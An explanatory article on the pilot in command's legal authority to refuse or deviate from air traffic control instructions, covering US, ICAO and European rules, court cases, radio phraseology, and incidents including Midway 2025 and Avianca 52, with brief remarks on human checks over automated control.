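# Pilot authority to refuse air traffic control instructions and human checks on automated flight control

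## Who controls an aircraft in controlled airspace

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Controllers on the ground direct aircraft, mostly by speaking to pilots over the radio, and the pilots fly them. Controlled airspace is the part of the sky where controllers provide this service, including the areas around busy airports and the altitudes at which airliners cruise. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and employs most of the controllers.

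A controller's instructions are mandatory, but they take effect only through the pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the operation and safety of the flight. The pilot may refuse an instruction that looks unsafe and, in an emergency, may act against it. A second person, on board the aircraft, can therefore check each instruction before it takes effect. Researchers are now building software that could do the controller's job, and aircraft already carry software that does much of the pilot's, so it is no longer clear what role that second person will have.

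### One flight and its controllers

In the FAA podcast episode *How Air Traffic Works*, Jennifer Ross, a manager at the agency's national command centre, traces an airline flight from Washington to San Francisco. Before the aircraft moves, the crew listen to a recording that gives the weather and the runway in use. According to Business Jet Traveler, they then call "clearance delivery" for their route, then ground control for directions to the runway, and finally the tower for permission to take off.

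Tower controllers rely mainly on what they can see through the tower windows, with help from radar. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an old study but still a clear account of the work, describes one display that shows traffic within about 15 miles and another, at some airports, that shows aircraft and vehicles on the ground. Controllers see less at night and in fog, and buildings can block their view. An airport structure that blocked the controllers' view contributed to a runway accident at Los Angeles in 1991, as did a lost flight strip, the slip of paper that reminds a controller what an aircraft is doing.

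The tower controls the flight for only about five miles. A terminal radar facility (a TRACON) then takes over, handling climbing and descending traffic out to 20 to 40 miles from the airport. Controllers there see each aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, beside a data block showing its call sign, altitude and ground speed. Much of this information comes from the transponder, an on-board radio that replies to the radar, so an aircraft without a working one appears only as a radar echo or, sometimes, not at all.

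A chain of en route centres, beginning with Washington Center, controls the flight during the cruise. The descent starts a little past Colorado. Northern California's TRACON takes over, followed by the San Francisco tower, a ground controller, and finally a ramp controller, who, according to Airways, may keep an early arrival waiting for its gate.

At each boundary, the flight's label flashes on the next controller's screen. Once that controller accepts the flight, the crew change frequency and introduce themselves. Controllers also routinely refuse flights. For example, a tower controller may refuse an arriving aircraft until the runway is sure to be clear. At least a dozen controllers handle any flight, according to Business Jet Traveler, and several dozen handle an airliner flying from New York to Los Angeles, according to AVweb's *Well Structured ATC*.

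### What only the cockpit knows

Controllers know where the surrounding traffic is, and flight crews mostly don't. Crews also usually aren't told the reason for an instruction. The FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, a section of the agency's manual for pilots, advises pilots who want an explanation to write or telephone the facility afterwards, because controllers don't have the time or the radio capacity to give one. Pilots therefore routinely comply with instructions without knowing the reasons for them, and they have reason to take those instructions seriously because the controller usually has information they lack.

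Controllers also lack information that pilots have, and weather is the clearest example. Controllers' radar detects only precipitation, and their screens show at most six levels of it, according to FLYING's *ATC Sees Weather, too*. Precipitation is a poor guide to turbulence. Under the FAA's *Weather Information* rules, a controller may describe what the radar shows as heavy or extreme precipitation but may not use the word "turbulence" for it. The crew can observe the cloud ahead through the window and with their own radar. FLYING's *Unveiling the Hidden Dynamics* concludes that pilots often have the more immediate and detailed information.

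An aircraft's data block has no field for the fuel left in its tanks, a failing engine, ice on the wings, smoke in the cabin, or the slowest speed at which the aircraft can safely fly at its present weight. The controller learns of these when someone reports them.

Only the crew are in a position to judge whether they can land safely. A controller clears an aircraft to approach on the basis of known traffic, and in low cloud may not be able to see the last mile of the approach. On an instrument approach, the crew descend to a set height, look for the runway or its lights, and climb away if they cannot see enough to land. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* also tells pilots to climb away whenever they determine that a safe landing is not possible.

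The FAA describes the duties of pilots and controllers as deliberately overlapping, so that if one party fails, the other may make up for it.

### Instrument flight, visual flight and separation

How much a controller does for a flight depends on the flight rules it follows. Under visual flight rules, a pilot stays clear of cloud, avoids other aircraft by looking out for them, and in some airspace need not talk to a controller. Under instrument flight rules, which airlines almost always use, the pilot files a flight plan, can fly through cloud by reference to the instruments, and proceeds on a controller's authorisation. When the weather allows, crews flying under instrument rules must also see and avoid other traffic, because visual flights may be nearby without the controller's knowledge.

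Separation is the minimum distance, sideways or in height, that controllers must keep between aircraft. The usual en route minimum is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) sideways or 1,000 feet in height, so one airliner can pass directly above another if 1,000 feet lie between them. The FAA's *Radar Separation* rules reduce the sideways minimum to 3 miles in most airspace near airports, where the radar is close and aircraft are slower, and require more distance behind large aircraft because of their turbulent wake. Above about 41,000 feet, the vertical minimum is generally 2,000 feet.

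Five miles sounds generous. Two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots each cover it in 20 seconds.

These figures apply between instrument flights. Until the FAA's *Separation* (2026) notice took effect on 28 October 2026, the agency had no defined standard for keeping a visual flight away from an instrument flight outside certain busy airspace around larger airports. Controllers giving radar service to visual flights must now use one of three methods: 500 feet of vertical separation, visual separation, or "target resolution", which means keeping the two symbols on the screen from touching. If they use target resolution and the aircraft will pass within a mile and a half of each other, each must be on a heading or course that the controller has assigned, unless it is already circling to land in the airport's visual traffic pattern. The FAA explains in the notice that a near mid-air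 collision is a pass at less than 500 feet and that the system exists to prevent collisions.

Under visual separation, a controller may ask a pilot who has another aircraft in sight to stay clear of it. A pilot who agrees takes over from the controller the responsibility for keeping the two aircraft apart, manoeuvring as necessary, and must tell the controller immediately if they lose sight of the other aircraft.

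### Clearances, instructions and the readback

Controllers mainly issue clearances and instructions. A clearance authorises a pilot to proceed under stated conditions, for example to follow a route, fly at an altitude or land. An instruction directs a pilot to take a specific action. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) gives "Go around" and "Clear the runway" as examples.

Clearances and instructions differ less in practice than they seem to. A crew cleared to land need not land, but a crew that has accepted a clearance to fly at 35,000 feet may not climb to 37,000 feet, because a pilot must keep to a clearance unless the controller amends it or an emergency arises. Pilots are also expected to carry out both clearances and instructions promptly.

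Under *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) text of the European rule, controllers issue clearances solely to separate and expedite traffic, based on the traffic they know about. A clearance does not certify that the flight is safe. The FAA adds that a clearance does not authorise a pilot to break a rule or operate unsafely. The FAA also leaves the pilot to decide whether "to accept or refuse the clearance issued", because the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft.

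Before acting on a spoken instruction, the pilot repeats its critical parts, which is called a readback. If the controller says "turn left heading two five zero" and hears back "two three zero", the controller must correct it. European rules require crews to read back route clearances, anything about entering or using a runway, and every assigned level, heading and speed. American practice is a little looser. Airborne pilots *should* read back altitudes, headings and runways, but the firm requirement covers instructions to stop short of a runway. The FAA's *VFR Pattern ATC Readback Handout* warns pilots not to confuse a readback with an acknowledgement, which confirms only that the pilot received the message.

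A readback checks whether the pilot heard the instruction correctly. It does not check whether the instruction was right, although the controller may notice a mistake on hearing it repeated. Recognizing that an instruction is wrong for a particular aircraft in a particular place takes judgement, and the pilot is usually the last person who can catch the error.

### From instruction to movement

Suppose a controller sees that two aircraft will cross at the same height. The controller chooses a new heading for one of them and gives it to the pilot over the radio. The pilot decides whether it is acceptable, reads it back, and either dials it into the autopilot or turns the aircraft by hand. The aircraft banks, and a few radar sweeps later the controller sees its track bend. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes control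 as a manual task in which software flags possible conflicts and the controller chooses what to do.

A bad command can die at several places along the way. The controller may think again before speaking, or a colleague at the next seat may object. The readback may expose a slip. The pilot may refuse, or the other pilot may speak up. Crews of other aircraft on the same frequency hear the exchange too, and one of them may realise that the instruction conflicts with their own. Even after the turn has begun, the controller can reverse it and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly something else. (TCAS, an on-board system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them, works independently of the ground.)

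Each of these people is a *human check*, meaning a person who can notice an unsafe command and stop or change it before it does harm. Someone who hears the command but cannot know about the thunderstorm ahead is not a check on flying into it, and someone who notices the danger with only two seconds left to act is hardly a check either.

Checks also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under *consent*, nothing happens until a person accepts. Spoken control works like this, because if the pilot misses the call, the aircraft carries on as before. Most text messages between controller and cockpit, known as data link, also require a person to accept before anything happens. One American rule explicitly requires the pilot's consent before controllers assign speed changes to aircraft at or above about 39,000 feet, where the air is so thin that the gap between too slow and too fast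 is narrow.

Under *veto*, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it. Pilots have this kind of control over their autopilot once they have programmed it. The aircraft will turn at the next point on the route whether or not anyone is paying attention. Automatic landing is a stronger case, since the system may fly the aircraft all the way to the runway while the crew watches, ready to take over.

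*Direct machine control* is an arrangement in which a software command moves the aircraft without a person having to accept it. For example, a computer on the ground could send a heading straight to the autopilot. The pilot's consent would not be needed, though the pilot could still veto the command if the cockpit had a disconnect button.

When a command is wrong, requiring the pilot's consent is safer than giving the pilot a veto, because a distracted pilot delays the command under consent but lets it through under veto. Consent can be more dangerous when the command is needed to prevent an accident. If two aircraft are converging and the controller calls for a turn, a pilot who is slow to accept leaves both on course to collide.

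Good controlling makes dangerous refusals rare. Carvell and colleagues explain that trainees at NATS, the UK's main air traffic provider, learn to keep aircraft apart so that, as far as possible, separation will hold even if nobody issues another instruction. For example, a controller clears a climbing aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below the traffic above it, and clears it to its requested level only once the two have passed. If the crew refuse or don't hear the second clearance, they stay at the first level and the aircraft remain separated. A refusal is dangerous mainly when somebody has already made a mistake and the next instruction is meant to correct it.

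## The rules that give the pilot the final say

In the United States, a pilot's power to refuse a controller rests on two short sections of the general operating and flight rules, part 91 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Section 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, while 14 CFR 91.123 requires that same pilot to comply with controllers. A close reading resolves the apparent conflict completely for clearances, but only mostly for instructions.

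### Section 91.3: final authority and emergencies

Under paragraph (a) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. This applies on every flight, with or without an emergency, but it doesn't excuse the pilot from any other rule.

Paragraph (b) allows the pilot to deviate from any rule of part 91 in an "in-flight emergency requiring immediate action", but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, for example, the crew may descend at once through altitudes for which they have no clearance, because the passengers need thicker air. The same emergency wouldn't excuse them for ignoring a controller's heading half an hour later, once everyone can breathe normally.

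Paragraph (c) requires a written report of the deviation only if the Administrator, the head of the FAA, asks for one. Charter pilots also fly under part 135, which has its own emergency clause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency operations*, anyone who uses that clause must send the FAA a report within ten working days, even if the agency doesn't ask for one.

Pilots are sometimes slow to admit that they have an emergency. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a section of its manual for pilots, divides emergencies into distress, such as fire or structural damage, and urgency. An aircraft is in at least an urgency condition as soon as its pilot becomes doubtful about position, fuel, weather or anything else that could affect safety. The FAA set this threshold low because it wants worried pilots to ask for help early. The threshold for breaking a rule is higher. A pilot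 who has begun to wonder about fuel should tell the controller now, but doesn't yet face an emergency "requiring immediate action" and can't yet leave an assigned altitude for that reason.

The regulation gives this power only to the pilot in command. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2023) notes that, if the pilot is incapacitated, an Emergency Autoland system may take over the aircraft and "deviate to meet that emergency". The manual therefore extends the pilot's excuse for deviating to an automated system in this one case.

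### Section 91.123: the duty to comply

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* has five paragraphs. Paragraph (a) covers clearances. Once a pilot in command has obtained one, they may not deviate from it unless

- they obtain an amended clearance,
- an emergency exists, or
- they are responding to a resolution advisory, which is an order from TCAS to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. (Its place on this list has a history of its own, which includes a mid-air collision.)

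Paragraph (a) also requires a pilot who is uncertain about a clearance to immediately ask for clarification. It allows a pilot flying under instrument rules to cancel the flight plan if the weather is good enough, except in Class A airspace, the high-altitude airspace where everyone flies under instrument rules.

Paragraph (b) prohibits anyone from operating an aircraft contrary to an instruction in an area where controllers are exercising control, "except in an emergency". It doesn't mention resolution advisories, but paragraph (c) implies that a pilot may also deviate from an instruction in response to one. Paragraph (c) requires a pilot who deviates from "an ATC clearance or instruction" in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory, to notify controllers as soon as possible, which would make little sense if the deviation itself were illegal.

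Paragraph (e) forbids pilots to follow clearances or instructions that a controller has issued to a different aircraft for radar control. Pilots can easily make this mistake on a crowded frequency with similar call signs, and it led to one of the more important court cases on the subject.

Paragraph (d) requires a pilot "given priority by ATC in an emergency" to "submit a detailed report of that emergency within 48 hours" to the manager of the control facility, if controllers request it. The duty applies even to a pilot who broke no rule. For example, a crew that asked for and received priority to land because of a sick passenger might have to write a report. Some training material gets this paragraph wrong. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a study page for pilots, labels it "Unable" and presents it as the rule that a pilot who can't comply with a clearance must say so and request an alternative.

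Section 91.123 doesn't contain the word "unable." The advice on the study page is sound, but it comes from the FAA's manual, which isn't law.

### Refusing before acceptance, deviating after it

In the FAA safety notice *New Animation @ Runway Safety Simulator*, Foresto (2021) reminds pilots that section 91.123 requires them to follow all clearances and instructions, "but the final decision to act on ATC's instruction rests with you". A pilot who can't comply safely should say "unable". The requirement to follow every instruction appears to conflict with the freedom to decide whether to act on it.

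Paragraph (a) applies only when "an ATC clearance has been obtained", so a pilot who hasn't accepted a clearance can refuse it without breaking the rule. Under the FAA manual, a pilot has a *responsibility* to request a different clearance if the one offered would break a rule or, in the pilot's opinion, put the aircraft in jeopardy. Requesting a change is a *privilege* if the pilot knows of a more practicable course or company procedures forbid the clearance.

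Pilots have much less authority to depart from a clearance once they have accepted it. A crew that accepts a climb to 37,000 feet and then finds the aircraft struggling to stay there needs an amended clearance before descending. If the controller can't give them one in time and the aircraft can't hold its height, they have an emergency, and they may descend and report it as soon as possible. They can't descend without an amended clearance just because it would be more comfortable.

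Instructions are harder to refuse than clearances. Paragraph (b) doesn't mention acceptance, so read literally, it binds the pilot to an instruction as soon as the controller gives it. Justice Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2012) make the distinction explicit. A Canadian pilot must comply with instructions "directed to and received by" them, but only with clearances "received and accepted". The American text makes the same distinction less plainly.

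The FAA's lawyers have taken the literal view. In a letter to a pilot named Karas, the FAA (2013) wrote that a pilot flying under visual rules who talks to a controller must comply with the controller's instructions, even in airspace where the pilot didn't have to make contact. Instructions "include headings, turns, altitude instructions and general directions".

That fits badly with an earlier letter, in which the FAA (2010) answered a question from a pilot named Doremire. Doremire asked about a visual flight near Los Angeles that is given a heading and altitude to keep it away from other traffic. The heading leads into airspace that the flight has no clearance to enter, and the frequency is too busy for the pilot to reach the controller. The FAA said that the pilot could turn away. It reasoned that a vector (an assigned heading) for traffic was neither a clearance nor an instruction, so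 turning away would not violate section 91.123, provided that the turn didn't create a collision hazard. It's difficult to see why an assigned heading would then be an instruction in 2013. A prudent pilot would assume that an assigned heading is binding.

When a pilot can't safely follow an instruction but there's no emergency, the pilot usually reports this and the controller issues a new instruction that replaces the first. The FAA assumes this will happen in its guidance on pilot and controller roles. It tells pilots to question any heading or altitude they believe is incorrect and to request an amendment whenever a clearance is "unacceptable from a safety standpoint". It goes further for speeds. A pilot should comply with an assigned speed unless it is slower or faster than the aircraft can safely fly, in which case the pilot should advise the controller. The pilot doesn't need to declare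 an emergency to decline a speed at which the wings would stall.

The FAA, however, describes this guidance as an overview that isn't meant to interpret the rules or to "extend or diminish responsibilities". Outside an emergency, a pilot who refuses an instruction, doesn't get a new one and carries on anyway is therefore relying on guidance that is weaker than the regulation.

The law firm Shackelford's *ATC Instructions Not Subject to Negotiation* describes a pilot who told a controller that he couldn't descend because doing so would use part of his fuel reserves. He later argued that he had responded "in the safest possible manner". But he hadn't declared an emergency, and the record showed that he had enough fuel to finish the trip. The judge found that he had violated both paragraphs (a) and (b), and suspended his licence for 60 days. He was right to tell the controller, but that wasn't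 enough because the danger he described didn't exist.

The two sections fit together well enough when the danger is real. An instruction that would fly the aircraft into a mountain creates an emergency once the pilot must either follow it or disobey it, and paragraph (b) then permits the pilot to disobey. The gap is in cases where complying would be unwise or uncomfortable, or would use up a margin the pilot would rather keep, but wouldn't create an emergency. In those cases, the pilot has a strong right to object but a weak right to disobey.

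Pilots must sometimes refuse an instruction. Reigel (2012), in *Don't Accept A Clearance If It Will Result In You Violating The Regulations*, describes an operator flying single-engine Cessna Caravans from the Bahamas to Fort Lauderdale. Controllers usually told the flights to descend to 4,000 feet thirty miles from shore, to separate them from jets. But a single-engine aircraft carrying passengers must generally stay close enough to land to glide there if the engine fails, and these flights couldn't do that from 4,000 feet. The FAA's lawyers concluded that the operator had to choose another route or request a different clearance, and that the controllers' wishes were no defence. Reigel, an aviation attorney, concludes that a pilot has a duty to reject instructions that would break the rules.

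### The international and European wording

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards for its member states to write into their own law. Over the high seas, its rules of the air apply directly and without exception. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024) and the *Easy Access Rules for Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA)* (2024), published by the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describe the pilot's authority in nearly identical language. The European text on unsatisfactory clearances below comes from the UK CAA's *Air traffic control clearances*, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU.

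| | United States | ICAO | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Over "the operation of that aircraft" | Over "the disposition of the aircraft while in command" | Same as ICAO |
| Breaking a rule | In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | When "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety" | Same as ICAO |
| Unsatisfactory clearance | Pilot's responsibility to request another (FAA manual, not regulation) | Pilot "may request" another | Pilot "shall inform ATC" |
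| After an emergency deviation | Notify controllers as soon as possible; written report if the FAA asks | Notify controllers as soon as circumstances permit, and tell them it was under emergency authority | Same as ICAO |

The international rule in the second row doesn't contain the word "emergency", so it seems to give pilots more freedom than the American rule. The difference is smaller for a flight under a controller's direction, where the international test is close to the American one. Such a flight must keep to its current flight plan, including any changes controllers have made, unless it obtains a new clearance or "an emergency situation arises which necessitates immediate action".

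The third row matters more. The ICAO sentence is a note attached to a standard, and it gives the pilot an option. The European version makes this a duty in the body of the rule, so a European pilot who silently accepts an unsatisfactory clearance has broken a regulation, while an American pilot who does the same has gone against the manual. If the pilot objects, both the ICAO and European texts say controllers will issue an amended clearance "if practicable". Neither text covers what happens if it isn't practicable. Presumably the pilot relies on final authority and, if necessary, on the emergency exception.

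Canada's rule lets a pilot deviate from a clearance or instruction to follow a resolution advisory, and also to respond to an on-board warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. American pilots who pull up at a ground warning have to rely on the general emergency exception, which would surely cover them. The Canadian rule, as published by Justice Canada, also requires the pilot to return to the last clearance or instruction immediately after the manoeuvre.

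The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which represents pilots' unions, interprets the ICAO rules as requiring pilots to determine whether they can safely carry out every part of a clearance before accepting it. *Pilots' Responsibilities when Accepting Air Traffic Control Clearances* (2021) says they must tell controllers if they can't, and must obtain an amendment if they later become unable to comply. IFALPA applies this even to routine requests for pilots to maintain their own separation from another aircraft. It tells pilots not to accept these until they have cockpit tools that help them do it, because judging a safe distance by eye, while allowing for the other aircraft's wake, is very difficult.

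### Emergencies of the pilot's own making

A pilot who caused an emergency can't use emergency authority as an excuse, the aviation attorney Kathy Yodice explains in *Emergency Authority*, written for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. This limit on the emergency exception isn't in the regulation. Judges and officials developed it over the years. Yodice gives the example of a visual flight that runs into cloud. If the pilot checked the forecasts and the weather closed in anyway, the exception protects whatever they had to do to get out, but it may not if they never looked at the forecasts.

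When the FAA issues an order against a pilot's certificate (the licence), the pilot can appeal to an administrative law judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that also investigates accidents. Further appeals go to the Board itself and then to a federal court of appeals. In one order concerning a pilot who changed his departure plan because of the weather, the NTSB said the judge could dismiss the charge only if the pilot hadn't deviated from his clearance, or if "a legitimate emergency, not of respondent's own making" excused him.

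In *Quinn v. Pena*, a pilot admitted several violations but argued that section 91.3(b) excused all of them. The judge and the Board rejected the defence because she had brought the emergency on herself, and the First Circuit agreed.

The Board also rejected an emergency defence in *Administrator v. Gibbs*, which Shackelford describes in *NTSB Affirms Rejection of Airman's Emergency Defense to Airspace Incursion*. A helicopter pilot entered the airspace around an airport with a control tower without first making radio contact. He argued that the weather had disoriented him and created an emergency. The Board affirmed a 45-day suspension.

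The doctrine stops pilots from skipping the planning, getting into trouble and then using that trouble to excuse everything that followed. But a pilot who has carelessly flown into cloud still has to get out, and the safest way may be to break a rule. Punishing the violation that saved the flight, instead of the carelessness before it, gives a frightened pilot a reason to hesitate. It would be better to charge the pilot only for the careless planning.

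Even a blameless pilot has to prove there was an emergency. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against a pilot named Benson, who had produced no evidence of a situation that required immediate action. The court added that it could presume a deviation from a clearance was careless unless the evidence showed otherwise.

### Sanctions and safety reports

The FAA usually suspends the certificate for a period. Shackelford's case notes give an idea of the range.

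Shackelford's *NTSB Rejects Airman's FMS Malfunction Defense* describes a pilot who blamed his flight management system, the computer that stores and flies the route. He received a 60-day suspension. He had never told controllers about a malfunction or an emergency, and he lost the emergency defence because he hadn't raised it in his written pleadings. Shackelford's *Emergency Defense to ATC Clearance Deviation Requires Explanation and Substantiation* describes a pilot who blamed his deviation from his clearance on wake turbulence from a Boeing 737 that had taken off ahead of him. The judge reduced his suspension from 120 days to 90.

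The longest suspension went to a pilot who was only 500 feet from his assigned altitude. In Shackelford's *Commercial Pilot Receives 160 Day Suspension for Altitude Deviation*, a controller told him to climb from about 17,000 feet to about 18,000 and stay there. He apparently reached that altitude and then sank to 17,500 feet, leaving him too close to another aircraft. The FAA can also revoke a pilot's certificate. An NTSB judge upheld an emergency revocation order against a pilot named Ellis on charges that included flying contrary to an instruction and flying dangerously close to another aircraft.

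None of these pilots had said "unable" and received a new clearance. As far as the notes show, they had deviated without saying anything or had explained afterwards. An objection made over the radio is recorded, and the recording is far better evidence than a pilot's recollection at a hearing.

A pilot who promptly reports an incident under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program can also avoid the penalty, but the violation may still go on the pilot's record. In the US Court of Appeals' *FAA v. Merrell*, the FAA waived any sanction because the pilot had filed in time, but it still sought a finding that he had broken the rules, which stays on a pilot's record. The waiver is also meant for inadvertent violations, so it does much more for a pilot who misheard an altitude than for one who heard it correctly and decided not to fly it.

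Pilots also can't count on controllers to warn them that they need to file a report. In one case before the NTSB, a crew argued that controllers hadn't told them promptly about a possible deviation, so they had missed the chance to report it and receive the waiver. The judge rejected the argument and affirmed the suspensions.

### When the pilot and the controller both err

*Merrell* is best known for a different question, that of who was at fault when a captain took an instruction meant for another airliner as his own and began to climb. He read the instruction back, but the other crew were reading it back at the same moment, so the controller never heard his mistake.

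The Board decided that the captain was not at fault. In a series of cases, it had excused pilots who honestly misheard an instruction and gave the controller a fair chance to correct them. According to AOPA's *FAA interpretive rule places the responsibility for compliance with ATC clearances*, the FAA set out to overturn that reasoning with an interpretive rule, a formal statement of what its own regulation means. The agency published the rule, *Pilot Responsibility for Compliance With Air Traffic Control Clearances and Instructions*, in April 1999. The appeals court then ruled for the FAA in *Merrell*, holding that the Board should have deferred to the agency's reading.

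The duties of pilots and controllers overlap to protect passengers, not to divide blame. When both fail, the pilot can't use the controller's failure as a defence, which is harsh on pilots.

The families of crash victims can sue both the airline and, if a controller was negligent, the US government for damages. A court can in principle hold both responsible, but courts give great weight to the pilot's final authority. In 1985 a Delta Air Lines jet flew into a thunderstorm on its approach to Dallas/Fort Worth and crashed. Delta argued that government employees, including controllers, had failed to pass on weather information. The trial court found that the crew's negligence in continuing the approach had caused the accident, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

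IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, takes an equally strict view. The pilot in command keeps full responsibility, whatever responsibility a controller assumes by issuing a clearance. The federation gives an example of how difficult this can be. When a controller takes an aircraft off its published route and assigns it headings over high ground, the crew may not know the minimum safe altitude, and even with the right chart they often find it hard to tell which sector they are in. They must refuse a heading they believe is unsafe, but they may have no good way to tell whether it is.

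## How a pilot refuses an instruction

The pilot checks the instruction against the state of the aircraft and answers. Most refusals take a few seconds of radio time and end with a different instruction that both pilot and controller accept. A pilot who gets no safe alternative and has no time to wait for one declares an emergency and does what the emergency requires.

### Hearing, testing and answering

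A pilot who missed part of a message says "say again" and can name the missing part. In its training script *Unable Transcript*, the FAA warns pilots not to parrot an instruction back, because a correct readback shows only that the pilot heard the words.

The pilot then compares the instruction with what the aircraft can do at that moment. Boldmethod's *10 times to say unable to ATC* (2018), from a pilot training site, lists typical mismatches, such as a descent instruction that comes too late for the aircraft to reach the required height, or a runway where the wind exceeds the aircraft's limits. In an example from Tennyson's *Aviation Speak*, a controller asks whether a pilot can accept a long diversion from the planned route. The pilot, who may need to calculate the fuel first, says "stand by". Until the pilot gives an answer, the controller has to plan as if the aircraft might not turn.

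"Unable" means the speaker can't comply with a specific instruction, request or clearance. The controller can't tell from that word alone what the aircraft could do, so Boldmethod advises pilots to add a brief reason if there is time. Suggesting an alternative also helps.

Suppose an airliner, Northern 421, is flying a heading of 330 degrees with a thunderstorm to its left. The controller transmits, "Northern 421, turn left heading two seven zero." The crew answer, "Unable two seven zero due to weather, request three one zero, Northern 421." The controller has another aircraft on that side and replies, "Northern 421, unable three one zero due to traffic, turn right heading three six zero." The crew see clear sky to the north and read back, "Right heading three six zero, Northern 421." The aircraft stays on 330 degrees until the crew and controller agree on a new heading.

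If heading 360 had also led into a storm, the crew could have refused again. If they had run out of time, they could have declared an emergency, turned away from the storm and told the controller as soon as they could. Under the FAA's *Emergencies*, a chapter of the rulebook for controllers, once a pilot declares an emergency, the controller gives help consistent with the pilot's requests but may recommend another course that the controller thinks would be better.

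### What each phrase obliges the controller to do

The table gives the American meanings, from the FAA and from NATCA (2021), the controllers' union.

| Pilot's phrase | What it means | What the controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Say again" | I missed all or part of that | Repeat it |
| "Stand by" | I need a moment | Wait, and assume neither yes nor no |
| "Unable" | I can't comply | Agree to a different clearance where that is practical and safe |
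| "Minimum fuel" | I can't accept any undue delay | Tell the next facility and watch for delays, but give no priority |
| "Pan-Pan" | I need help soon, but not immediately | Handle it as an emergency |
| "Mayday" | I am in grave and imminent danger | Give maximum assistance |

When a pilot says "unable", the controller is obliged to do less than student pilots may think. The FAA says only that controllers should honour a request for a different clearance to the extent that practicality and safety allow. In *When to say 'unable'*, a column for AOPA, the American pilots' association, Brown tells student pilots that a controller would "have to give" them an alternative, but the alternative might be a long wait.

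A pilot who says "minimum fuel" is warning the controller that an emergency is possible, not declaring one or asking to land first. Under the international rule, which IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* reproduces, a pilot says it after committing to land at a particular airport, when any change to the clearance might mean landing with less than the final reserve. For a jet, the final reserve is enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes.

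A pilot who expects to land with less than the required fuel reserve, even at the nearest suitable airport, must say "Mayday fuel". This tells the controller that the aircraft needs and expects priority, according to *Fuel Emergencies*, a guide for controllers. The FAA also tells pilots who need priority to declare an emergency and report their remaining fuel in minutes. Minutes are more useful than pounds or kilograms because the controller doesn't know how fast the aircraft is burning fuel.

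### Refusing by going around

A landing clearance doesn't oblige a crew to land. They can refuse it without telling the controller first, by abandoning the approach and climbing away, which is called a go-around or missed approach. They then tell the controller what they did and why.

Abandoning an approach is safe partly because everyone knows in advance where the aircraft will go. Each published instrument approach includes a route and a height for aircraft that don't land, and the crew follow these unless the controller assigns something else. A crew that abandons the approach early must still follow its path over the ground to the point where the missed approach begins before turning. Once safely climbing, the crew ask for another approach, a place to wait or a different airport.

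On 25 February 2025, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 with 142 people on board was approaching runway 31C at Chicago Midway in clear weather, and the tower had cleared it to land. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the pilots noticed a business jet taxiing towards their runway and assumed it would stop. The first officer told investigators that he heard the 737's automatic call at 100 feet and then realised the jet wasn't stopping. He called for a go-around and the captain flew it. The 737 passed less than 200 feet behind the jet and landed safely a few minutes later.

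An airliner descending normally through 100 feet is about eight seconds from the ground, which is too little time to discuss anything with the tower.

Nothing was wrong with the landing clearance when the controller issued it. The ground controller had told the jet, a Flexjet Challenger 350, to cross one runway and stop before 31C. Its crew first read the instruction back wrongly, then correctly after the controller repeated it. But they didn't recognise the first runway as a runway, because it looked like a taxiway, and so they took 31C for the runway they had permission to cross. They looked both ways and didn't see the 737. As they neared the runway, the ground controller told them again to stop, and nobody on the jet acknowledged the call. By then only the Southwest crew could prevent the collision. (Both cockpit voice recordings had been overwritten, so the account of what the pilots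 saw and said rests on their statements and interviews.)

A go-around uses fuel, however, and a crew that has almost none left can't safely refuse to land.

### Avianca 52: a crew that never said "emergency"

On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 flying from Medellín, Colombia, ran out of fuel near New York's Kennedy airport and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. It had taken off with enough fuel for a little over six hours, and the flight should have taken four hours and 40 minutes. Bad weather and heavy traffic led controllers to hold it in the air three times, for a total of 77 minutes.

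Around the start of the third hold, controllers told the crew to expect further clearance at 8:30 pm, and then at 8:39. The NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) suggests that the pilots may have taken these times as promises. They were only estimates, which also tell a crew when to begin the approach if the radio fails. By the time the crew spoke up, they no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport.

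At 8:44 pm, the controller postponed the expected time again, to 9:05. The first officer, who handled the radio, said, "I think we need priority." He said that they could hold for about five more minutes. When asked about the alternate, he said that they no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston. A second controller had been listening but was starting a telephone call to New York approach control, and he later said that he had missed part of the message about Boston. He told approach control only that the flight could hold for five more minutes.

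Approach control therefore treated the flight as routine and turned it through a full circle to space it behind other traffic. The pilots thought they had explained their situation, and the flight engineer said in the cockpit, "They are giving us priority." The controllers thought they had dealt with the problem by letting the aircraft leave the hold.

On the first approach the aircraft met wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and sank too low. The pilots couldn't see the runway and went around at 9:23. The captain said, "Tell them we are in emergency." The first officer read back the new heading and added that they were running out of fuel. When the captain asked whether he had told them, the first officer said he had. The NTSB thought the captain's English was probably too limited to follow the first officer's radio calls.

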